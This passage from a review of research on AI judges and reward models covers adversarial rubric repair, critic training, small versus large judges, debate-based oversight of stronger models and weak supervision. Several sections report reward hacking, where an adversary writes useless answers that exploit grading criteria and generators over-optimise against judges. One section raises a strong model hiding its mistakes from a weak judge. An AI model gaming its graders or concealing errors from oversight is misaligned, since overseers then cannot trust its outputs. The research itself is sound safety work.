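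1. An adversary reads the criteria and writes an answer that meets as many as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the criteria.
2. The judge scores both. The task passes if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20.
3. If it doesn't, a model rewrites the task and proposes new criteria. A criterion that earns points survives only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one doesn't. A criterion that deducts points must do the reverse.
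4. The adversary attacks again. The loop adopts the rewrite only if the useless answer has lost ground to the honest one.

The task enters the training set after at most two rounds of repair, even if the adversary can still beat it. Only the generator's weights change, but a language model also uses the successful attacks and the generator's mistakes to rewrite the prompts for creating future tasks and criteria.

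One task was about preventing strokes in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls. The original criteria did not catch two errors in an answer, which gave the patient one point for age instead of two on a stroke-risk scale and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the test results needed to justify it. After the repair added criteria for these errors, the generator's average reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

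The researchers tested 9B generators on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with criteria written by physicians. With fixed prompts and no repairs, the generator scored 0.424. Letting the prompts evolve raised this to 0.506, and adding the adversary and repairs raised it to 0.533. Evolving the prompts therefore accounted for three-quarters of the gain. When the official GPT-5.4 judge graded the same answers, the full method's lead over the fixed-prompt version was slightly larger.

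Some of the new information came from a GPT judge, but the method gained almost as much when a frozen copy of the original 9B model filled every role except the generator. In that setup, it beat fixed prompts by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 4.0 when Dai and colleagues also removed retrieval. The medical references thus seem to have supplied much of the information the model could not have worked out by itself.

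Repairs made cheating harder but did not prevent it. They reduced the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but after the first repair during training, the adversary found another way to cheat in 247 of 293 cases. Repairs can also introduce errors, because the test treats everything in the honest answer as correct. If the honest answer gives a wrong dose and the useless one gives no dose, a criterion requiring the wrong dose passes the test.

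### A critic whose claims can be checked

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find likely errors but uses an outside check to decide whether they are real. When the generator writes a biography, the critic flags a claim as likely false, and a validator checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.

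A biography is fully correct only if every claim in it is correct, so finding one false claim is enough to reject it. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to prompt s passes check c and 0 if it fails. The generator should maximise the average of R, and the critic should minimise it. If one of a biography's 20 claims is false, a perfect critic would find it with one check, while a critic that checked one claim at random would find it 5% of the time.

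Both models learn through DPO. The generator's preferred outputs are those that passed the check, and the critic's preferred criticisms are those that identified real errors.

With an 8B generator writing eight sentences per person, 88.9% of the claims were correct when a critic picked which claims to check, compared with 86.7% when every claim was checked. Using the critic took 76,800 checks instead of 438,949. Accuracy dipped slightly at first because the untrained critic often picked true claims or trivial errors.

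A second experiment, with a 4B generator, compared a frozen critic with one that kept learning. The table shows the average number of claims per biography.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

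Training with the frozen critic produced the higher share of correct claims, partly because the generator learned to make fewer claims. With the updated critic, the generator made more correct claims than before training and far fewer false ones. Which result is better depends on how much a reader values four extra facts against one extra error. The generator's claims eventually passed about 81% of the frozen critic's checks but only about 60% of the updated critic's, so the updated critic was still finding errors.

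In programming, the critic proposes test cases. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% during training, while an updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, and the one trained with the updated critic solved 93.3%, a difference of only two problems.

An outside source gives the verdict, so a bad critic can miss errors but cannot cause a true claim to be marked false. The results with random verdicts show how much the method depends on that source. Wu and colleagues suggest using the method for stories too, but no reference work can settle whether a story's ending is moving.

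### How the methods differ

The gains in this table are on different scales, so they cannot rank the methods.

| Method | Source of labels | What developers update | Gain from updating | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comments | an expert grades recent outputs | judge's prompt or weights | later judges recovered full performance, the first did not | cost, and the expert's own errors |
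| J-Zero | how the answers were made | judge's weights | 1.7 points on checkable tests, 4.4 on open-ended ones | the assumed winner may be worse |
| EvoLM | newer answers count as better | criteria writer's weights | 0.3 to 0.6 points with the same kinds of pair | rewards decline once the generator gets worse |
| RRI | honest answers, medical references and a judge model | criteria and task-writing prompts | 8.2 points from new prompts, 2.7 from attacks and repairs | most repaired criteria can still be cheated |
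| RLAC | Wikipedia or program tests | critic's weights | 3.8 more correct claims, 1.1 more false ones | errors that the critic misses or nobody can check |

The methods would also respond differently if a generator started ending every story with a speech about hope. An expert who dislikes the speeches would mark them down in the next grading round. EvoLM would treat the newer stories as better, so its criteria could come to require a speech. In J-Zero, the generator's stories would have speeches and the task writer's might not, so the first kind of pair would favour speeches. The split-task pairs might count against speeches if the task writer left the speech out when combining the parts. RRI would correct the problem only if its frozen models marked the speeches as a fault, and RLAC would have no fact to check.

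## Small judges compared with larger models

Training one generator can take more than a million judgments, so developers want a judge that is small and cheap to run. Many studies report that a small judge matches or beats a much larger model, but "match" can mean three different things:

- The small judge agrees with the labels on a fixed test as often as the larger model does.
- It picks equally good outputs when a generator offers several.
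- A generator trained on its rewards becomes equally good.

Most of the evidence comes from fixed tests, because they take few resources to run. A small gap between two judges on a fixed test can become a large one when they have to pick an answer. Suppose a generator solves a hard problem in one of ten attempts, and a judge compares every pair of attempts. If the judge prefers a right solution to a wrong one 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the right solution has a 63% chance of winning all nine of its comparisons (0.95⁹). If the judge is right 90% of the time, the chance is only 39%. Training a generator is an even harder test of the judge, because the generator's outputs drift towards whatever the judge overrates.

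### Agreement with labels on fixed tests

The largest training effort is FARE, a pair of judges by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*. One judge has 8B parameters, and the other has 20B, of which it uses 3.6B for each token. They learned from 2.5 million examples, about 1.4 million of them from existing collections that people and leading AI models had labelled. The researchers made the rest, mostly by grading up to 20 answers to a question against a known correct answer. They trained the judges by rejection sampling, drawing four judgments per example and keeping one correct judgment at random. FARE is therefore evidence of what a small judge can learn from a great deal of data, but it is not evidence that a few labels are enough.

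The table compares FARE-20B's accuracy with that of its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, and three larger models. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the step where a mathematical solution goes wrong, and it has its own scoring formula. When2Call tests whether a judge can identify when a model should use a tool.

| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | When2Call | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
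| gpt-oss-20B | 59.4 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 61.3 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| J1-70B | 60.0 | 72.8 | 82.7 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.3 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 70.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

FARE-20B beats J1-70B on all three tests they share. But before any judge training, its base model, gpt-oss-20B, was already within about a point of J1-70B on two of those tests and seven points ahead on the third. J1-70B was trained from an older Llama model, so their base models differ in age as well as size. gpt-oss-120B, the larger model in FARE-20B's family, scored higher than FARE-20B on JudgeBench, PPE Correctness and RM-Bench without any judge training.

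FARE-20B scores 20 points below GPT-5 on JudgeBench and slightly above it on When2Call, where it had the advantage of training on preference pairs from the same project. Its best result is on ProcessBench, where training raised its score by more than ten points and brought it level with GPT-5.

The 8B judge gained less. On PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, it scored about a point below the standard Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size. It did better than Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench (55.7% against 52.3%) and much better on When2Call.

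In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge of images and text on far less data, about 70,000 examples. MJ1 is often described by its 3B active parameters, the number it uses for each token, but it has 30B in total. It therefore runs quickly but needs much more memory than a 3B model.

MJ1 compares two responses in a fixed order:

1. It describes the images.
2. It lists the claims that each response makes.
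3. It checks those claims against its descriptions.
4. It compares the responses on a set of criteria.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The descriptions come first because models tend to attend less to an image as they write more text. On samples of 500 pairs, this prompt alone raised the untrained model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning.

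Kumar and colleagues next trained the model to copy example reasoning, then trained it further with GRPO. The reward was 1 for choosing the right response, up to 0.2 for correct formatting, and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, they swapped the two responses, along with every mention of them in the judge's descriptions, claims and checks. The judge then rewrote only its final comparison and scores. It earned the consistency reward if it still preferred the same response in its new position.

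On MMRB2, a set of 4,000 human-labelled pairs, the trained judge MJ1 scored 77.0%, compared with 58.5% for its starting model and 76.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its lead over Gemini is about 30 pairs. MJ1 was better at judging images generated from text (80.2% against 74.4%) and image editing (78.1% against 74.9%), but about three points behind on visual reasoning and on responses that mix text and images. Its training data had 50,000 examples of image generation and editing, and none of mixed responses.

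Most of MJ1's improvement came from training, since the prompt added only two to four points. Kumar and colleagues did not train a version without the five-step structure, so the benefit of combining the structure with training is unclear. They also do not report a result for Gemini with the same prompt, which might have erased MJ1's lead of less than a point.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had clearer success on human labels, with even less data. In *FairJudge*, they trained an 8B judge on 16,000 examples. On the human-labelled PandaLM test, the judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for its starting model and 72.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. On a second test, JudgeLM, the 72B model had slightly higher agreement, at 79.6% against 78.8%.

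FairJudge also beat DeepSeek-V3, which has 671B parameters, by 12 points on the PandaLM test. But even the untrained Qwen3-8B beat DeepSeek-V3 by five points on this test, so the difference in size makes FairJudge's win look more impressive than it is.

### What size still adds

Among models with no judge training, larger ones usually agree with people more often. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL on human choices between generated images. The 4B model agreed with people 60.9% of the time, the 8B model 63.6% and the 32B model 67.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the 32B model's margin over chance was about 60% larger than the 4B model's. In the MMRB2 results that Kumar and colleagues report, however, the 235B version scored lower than the 32B version, at 62.9% compared with 64.6%.

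*GenArena* also reports that small open models outperform GPT-5. On a test of image edits, Qwen3-VL 8B was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5 75.5%. But the small model compared the edits in pairs, while GPT-5 scored each one separately. When the 8B model also scored them separately, its accuracy fell to 58.3%. On MMRB2's image-editing pairs, GPT-5 was right 73.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL 8B 61.7%, so the small model probably won in *GenArena* more because of the pairwise format than because of its ability.

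Average accuracy can also hide a judge's most serious mistakes. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, had models judge the severity of safety failures in conversations based on eight Norwegian scenarios. They used GPT-5 as the reference and counted how often a smaller judge rated a case "low" or "pass" when GPT-5 had rated it "high" or "critical". The 4B judge missed 44% of these cases. The 35B and 122B judges each missed about 10%, and GPT-5 missed 4% when it judged the same conversations again.

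A judge with a 44% miss rate would be a bad choice for deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release. Going from 35B to 122B barely improved the results, so the risk in this study comes from using very small judges. The result does not rule out a good 4B safety judge, because the labels came from GPT-5, not people, and none of the small judges was trained for the task.

Reasoning can partly make up for a model's small size. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models on the four parts of RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives average accuracy over the four parts.

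| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| 1.7B | 67.6 | 77.9 |
| 4B | 79.1 | 89.7 |

Reasoning added about ten points at every size, so the 1.7B model with reasoning scored nearly as high as the 4B model without it. Reasoning typically took 1.3 to 3 times as much computation. Showing the 4B model seven worked examples instead of having it reason took about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points.

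Even with reasoning, the smallest model (0.6B) stayed below 50% on difficult chat questions and on safety, slightly worse than guessing. On safety, written criteria helped the two larger models more than reasoning did. The 4B model rose from 84.2% to 95.3% with criteria, but only to 87.7% with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues did not include a large model, so their results show how to improve a small judge but not whether it can match a large one.

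Not every small judge benefits from writing before it answers. FARE-8B averaged 69.2% on five pairwise tests when it gave only a verdict and 66.0% when it wrote a critique first. FARE-20B scored about the same either way on those tests, but its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3 without written reasoning. The conflict may arise because a trained judge's short critique differs from Qwen3's long reasoning, and because 40% of FARE-8B's training examples had no critique.

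### Choosing among several outputs

The second meaning of a match is the subject of JETTS, a benchmark by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. They tested ten judges of 7B to 70B on answers from generators of 6.7B to 72B. For each question, the judge chose among ten answers by the same generator. One was the default answer, which the generator writes by taking the most likely token at every step, and the other nine were random samples. The benchmark measures how much the judge's choices help:

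helpfulness = (score of the judge's picks − score of the default answers) / (score of perfect picks − score of the default answers)

A judge scores 1 if it always picks the best answer and 0 if its picks are only as good as the default answers.

Small judges looked much weaker on JETTS than on fixed tests. The 8B version of Skywork-Critic scores only about four points below the 70B version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness on JETTS is 0.039, compared with 0.177 for the 70B version. SFR-Judge's helpfulness on JETTS also falls, from 0.171 at 70B to 0.035 at 8B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because the two answers in each pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. Answers from the same generator have fewer such clues.

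JETTS also tested whether judges could guide an answer while the generator was still writing it. The generator proposes ten versions of the first line, the judge keeps the best five, and the generator continues each of these in two ways, giving ten candidates again for the judge to narrow down, and so on line by line. The best judge, SFR-Judge 70B, had a helpfulness of 0.138, while a 7B process reward model, trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, reached 0.195.

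The 7B scorer beat judges ten times its size because it had been trained on steps, while the judges had been trained to assess finished answers. This result counts against judges that write reasons, but not against small models. The scorer gives only scores, so it can't replace the judges for developers who want written reasons.

The judges' critiques were of little use to the generators either. Zhou and colleagues had generators revise their answers using a judge's critiques. For every judge, revision did no better than at least one of two simpler options: keeping the default answer or picking from ten samples. Some critiques praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, and others led to stylistic changes that made correct answers wrong.

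FARE does much better than the judges in the original JETTS study. On hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, an 8B Llama generator's default answers were right 24.7% of the time, and a perfect judge's picks would have been right 53.5% of the time. FARE-20B's picks were right 50.8% of the time, a helpfulness of 0.91. Its picks were 14 percentage points more accurate than SFR-Judge 70B's and 21 points more accurate than Skywork-Critic 70B's.

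Training the judge made a difference here. When both models wrote critiques, FARE-20B's picks were right 49.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for its starting model, gpt-oss-20B. On JudgeBench the two had been only five points apart. FARE's training data included graded answers to other MATH questions, which probably helped. The gain was smaller in programming. On BigCodeBench, FARE-20B's picks raised the same generator's score from 31.7% to 41.8%, while perfect picks would have raised it to 56.8%.

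FARE-20B improved on the default answers in all 24 combinations of generator and test. FARE-8B did so in 19, and all five failures involved generators of 32B or more. On this evidence, a 20B judge can beat 70B judges at choosing answers, but an 8B judge is not a reliable substitute when the generator is large.

### Training a generator

The third meaning has the least evidence. Xu and colleagues used FARE to grade answers while a 7B Qwen model learned to solve problems in mathematics and other subjects. The Qwen model's average score on six tests rose from 34.3% before training to 45.2% with FARE-20B as the grader. Based on the reported gains, the average was about 43% with FARE-8B, 41% with an earlier trained grader, and 40% with a program that compared the text of the answers.

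FARE was given the correct answer each time, so it only had to recognise that, say, "0.5" and "1/2" are the same. That is much easier than judging a story or an explanation. On a hard test of this kind of answer checking, FARE-20B scored 85.1%, gpt-oss-120B 88.3% and GPT-5 90.5%, but nobody trained generators with the two larger models to find out whether the difference mattered.

Ye and Benton's story judge comes closer to such a match. It eventually replaced a much stronger expert model without loss, but it needed tens of thousands of the expert's gradings to do so. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, however, larger answer-only judges still did better.

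### Which comparisons are fair

The table lists the main claims. In the fifth column, the small judge's result comes first. Figures are percentages of correct choices unless otherwise noted.

| Small judge | Larger model | Task | Labels from | Result | Was the larger model trained for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoJudge, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | comparing answers about videos | the loop | 98.6 against 93.2 | no |
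| DeepfakeJudge, 7B | Qwen-3-VL-235B-Thinking | rating explanations of deepfakes | two people | error of 0.50 against 0.95 | no |
| Lin and colleagues' judge, 11B | Llama, 90B | comparing answers about images | people, with help from AI | 53.8 against 53.9 | no |
| FARE, 20B | J1, 70B | comparing answers on JudgeBench | known answers | 64.3 against 60.0 | yes |
| FARE, 20B | SFR-Judge, 70B | picking one of ten solutions | known answers | ahead by 14 points | yes |
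| MJ1, 30B (3B active) | Gemini 3 Pro | comparing images and text | people | 77.0 against 76.3 | no |
| FairJudge, 8B | Qwen2.5, 72B | comparing answers | people | 76.8 against 72.8 | no |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B, untrained | GPT-5 | judging image edits | people | 83.7 in pairs against 75.5 separately | no |
| Step scorer, 7B | SFR-Judge, 70B | guiding answers line by line | known answers and program tests | helpfulness of 0.195 against 0.138 | only on finished answers |

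In six of the nine rows, the larger model had no training for the task. Five of those six compare a trained judge with a larger general-purpose model, which tests whether training can make up for size. That is the right comparison for a developer choosing between a small trained judge and a large off-the-shelf model, but it does not show that size stops mattering once both models are trained.

When researchers trained judges of several sizes on the same data, the largest usually performed best, as with VideoJudge, DeepfakeJudge and J1. FairJudge also did best at its largest size, 8B, although its 2B version agreed with people slightly more often than its 4B version. None of these studies trained a model as large as the leading commercial ones on the same judging data.

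*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concluded that specialised judges were unsuitable for work outside their speciality. A developer who needs to judge many kinds of output might therefore need several small judges, which would reduce the savings. The paper also found that several general models of 32B or more, and a few smaller ones, including a 14B Qwen model, agreed strongly with people.

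The strongest general-purpose models in the table, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025. None of these studies compares a small trained judge with a leading model released in 2026, which would probably be harder to beat. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 made no errors with the basic prompt, so a small judge could at best tie with it on that test. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, made 13 errors with the same prompt and was right 94.8% of the time.

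Small models are also improving as judges, even without judge training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares the newer Qwen3.6-27B with the 235B Qwen3 model from 2025. The 27B model scored higher on JudgeBench (84.0% against 77.5%) and slightly higher on RewardBench 2 (76.5% against 76.1%), and it ran on one server node instead of four. Newer models are not always better judges, since Qwen3.5-35B, also recent, scored only 65.5% on RewardBench 2. The Apertus developers chose the 27B model as the judge for online DPO because of its cost and its results on fixed tests. Those results are weak evidence of how good a generator it would train.

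## Judging models stronger than the judge

A small judge that matches a larger one saves money. Some researchers hope for more, because people will need help to supervise models whose work they cannot check. If a cheap judge trained on human labels could grade a generator stronger than itself, people could steer that generator's training without following everything it writes. The argument rests on four premises:

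1. Checking an answer is easier than producing it, so the judge can be weaker than the generator.
2. The judge notices mistakes that the generator could not fix by itself.
3. The generator can learn from rewards that are few or partly wrong.
4. People can supply labels good enough to train the judge and to test it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

A judge can reject a faulty program by finding one input on which it fails, even if the judge couldn't write a better program. Approving a program is harder, because the judge has to be confident that no such input exists.

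In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic could help a weak model judge a stronger one. The stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it as proposer, then agreed or disagreed with that answer as critic and gave reasons. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

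In the table, the gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the answer itself, as a share of its correct verdicts in a reviewed sample.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Solved alone: strong model, judge | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
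| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing is the least certain of the three, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

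In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems by itself and classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model solves 70% of problems, a checker that approves all its answers is right 70% of the time, and one that rejects some answers does better if more than half of its rejections are justified. The two pairings that gained nothing also had large gaps between checking and solving accuracy.

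Debate instead helped when the critic classified answers better than the judge did from the answer alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The judge also had to treat the criticism as a claim to check. When gpt-oss-20B was given a criticism, it mostly summarised it and stopped working through the answers. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't establish which matters more, or whether both reflect how capable the models are.

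Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer trains the generator to repeat it. A single critique gave the full benefit, and further rounds rarely changed a verdict.

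But the judges in the three successful pairings ended up within three points of the critic's score. In effect, each weak judge repeated the stronger model's assessment of its own answer. This is useful if the critic is honest, but it offers little protection against a strong model that hides its mistakes. Elasky and colleagues did not test such a model or train a generator on the judges' verdicts.

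Programming problems and puzzles are also easier to check than to solve, because one counterexample is enough to reject an answer. Without such a decisive test, checking can be harder. *rTaste* (2026) had research agents each propose five inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper, then compared the agents' expectations with the outcome of every experiment. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

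### Critics that give no verdict

A weak model might still help a stronger one by suggesting what to reconsider. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The weak model did not have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

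| Test | Strong model, critic | One attempt: alone → with critic | 16 attempts: alone → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4 14B, 3.8B | 50.5 → 52.0 | 83.8 → 90.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4 14B, 3.8B | 61.6 → 72.1 | 77.8 → 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3 8B, 1.7B | 71.7 → 75.0 | 86.7 → 90.0 |

The gain in mathematics amounts to two problems out of 60. The larger gain in following instructions may owe more to the second try than to the critic, because Jin and colleagues did not test the strong model revising without a critique. They did deliberately reuse bad critiques, where possible ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With these, the strong model still reached 88.0% on instructions in 16 attempts, keeping most of the improvement. On the science questions it reached only 83.3%, slightly below its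 score without any critic, so the content of the critique mattered there.

Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises them, and the strong model revises. For each critique that passes a filter, training moves the strong model's next-word probabilities without the critique closer to its probabilities with the critique. The strong model should then not need a critic when people use it.

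Average accuracy in following instructions rose from 61.6% to a best of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% midway through training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. Reporting the best score on the test questions overstates the method's gains, particularly for science.

The filter is a bigger problem for the oversight argument. It keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a second check for relevance. The method therefore needs the right answer to every training question, even though the weak model itself gives no verdicts. Jin and colleagues report no run that used the same correct answers without the critiques. Their experiments are evidence that a weak critic can help when there is a trustworthy way to check answers, but they don't show what happens without one.

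### Mistakes that the judge shares with the generator

If a generator has learned incorrectly how a statistical test works, a judge that learned the same error from similar training data will approve the resulting mistake, however carefully it checks.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, looked for this pattern. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model make four damaged copies of each, every copy with a different kind of error, such as a reversed condition in a program. A model then revised each of the 2,000 copies twice, once with a simulated user's comment on how to fix the error and once without it. In some cases only the revision made with the comment fixed the error, so a good judge should prefer that one.

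When Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected one 80.8% of the time, compared with only 67.6% for Qwen3-8B itself. These figures alone are weak evidence of shared mistakes, because Qwen3-8B is a worse judge in general.

In a second comparison, Gemini 3 Flash was always the judge and Qwen3-8B always wrote the revisions. The researchers divided the cases by whether Flash could fix the planted error itself. Flash chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed the user's comment. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty, since an error that one model can't fix is probably hard for any model to notice. The lower figure is still the relevant one for oversight, because the errors that remain in a strong generator's work will tend to be those that the generator could not fix alone.

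A somewhat stronger judge did not help. On the errors that Flash had failed to fix without a comment, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred Flash's corrected revision 54.6% of the time, and Flash itself preferred it 54.4% of the time, with ties counted as failures. The two models come from the same developer and may share more weaknesses than two unrelated models would.

The judge could detect the planted errors when it compared an original answer with its damaged copy. It preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for each kind of error. Those two texts differed in little except the error, but the revisions differed in many ways, and the judge tended to reward changes of style. Tests made from lightly damaged copies can therefore greatly overstate how well a judge would find the same errors in ordinary work.

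Using a judge from another developer may not make its opinions independent. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models a research goal and the results so far, then asked which direction to pursue next. The models often disagreed with the papers' human authors, and several models departed from the authors' choices in some of the same ways. These departures are not necessarily mistakes, since the authors could have chosen badly. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they already share the same tendencies.

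### Learning from few, wrong or self-made labels

A judge with many flaws might be good enough if generators can learn from poor rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5B to 8B parameters with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Normally a right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The researchers weakened this supervision in three ways.

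They first cut the number of training problems to eight. A Qwen model that had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics still gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, before its training reward levelled off at step 302. A run with 2,048 problems did no better at that step. A 3B Llama model gained only 10.8 points, and its reward levelled off after 55 steps because it had largely memorised the eight answers.

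The researchers next replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The Llama models, and Qwen on the unfamiliar graph puzzles, did worse once half of the labels were wrong.

Finally, they removed the labels. One version rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and another rewarded it for being confident. Rewarding confidence made every model collapse. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training. A general 3B Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it learned to give the same output every time.

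The 70% figure does not show that a judge can be wrong most of the time. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, so part of the gain probably comes from abilities the model already had. A wrong label also stays the same whatever the generator writes, whereas a generator can over-optimise against a judge. It can also over-optimise against self-made rewards, which are the ones that collapsed.

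The models that did well under weak supervision in mathematics were more likely to give reasoning that supported their answers, as rated by another model. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, but many of its correct answers did not follow from the reasoning before them. To test whether this unsupported reasoning was a cause of Llama's failure, the researchers fine-tuned a 3B Llama model on 43,500 problems before reinforcement learning. One version learned from full worked reasoning and the other from the final solutions alone. Only the version trained on worked reasoning could then learn from eight examples and from majority votes. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning strengthened the effect and also made the model robust to wrong labels.

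This is good news for supervision of reasoning, but trustworthy labels are now needed at an earlier stage. The researchers kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, which they could do because the problems had known answers.

### Choosing between research proposals

Many tasks have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one of them, deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each one. They first rated alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

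Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgments made with strong confidence. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose confident ratings were at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, so the 77% describes human performance on unusually clear cases.

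The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. Nearly all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way because there are so few pairs.

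Unreliable labels explain only part of Fable 5's low score. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two researchers make independent mistakes and are each right with probability p. Then:

P(they agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% gives p ≈ 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match the labels only 87% of the time. A judge that matched them 60% of the time would be right on about 64% of the pairs, still far below the researchers' accuracy. The 53% agreement before discussion gives a p of only about 0.62.

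Some of the models' failures look fixable. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

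The researchers' own disagreements are harder to remove. About 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions arose because someone had misread a proposal, which more time might prevent. The schedule allowed about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the *TASTE* forum post argued that neither the people nor the models had enough to form a considered opinion. But another 23% were about facts that nobody yet knew, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% were about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

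Experiments can settle some of those factual questions, and models do much better when experiments determine the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to study, so this result is consistent with the low scores on proposals. But it suggests that those scores are a poor measure of models' overall research ability.

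### Scarce labels and unreliable labels

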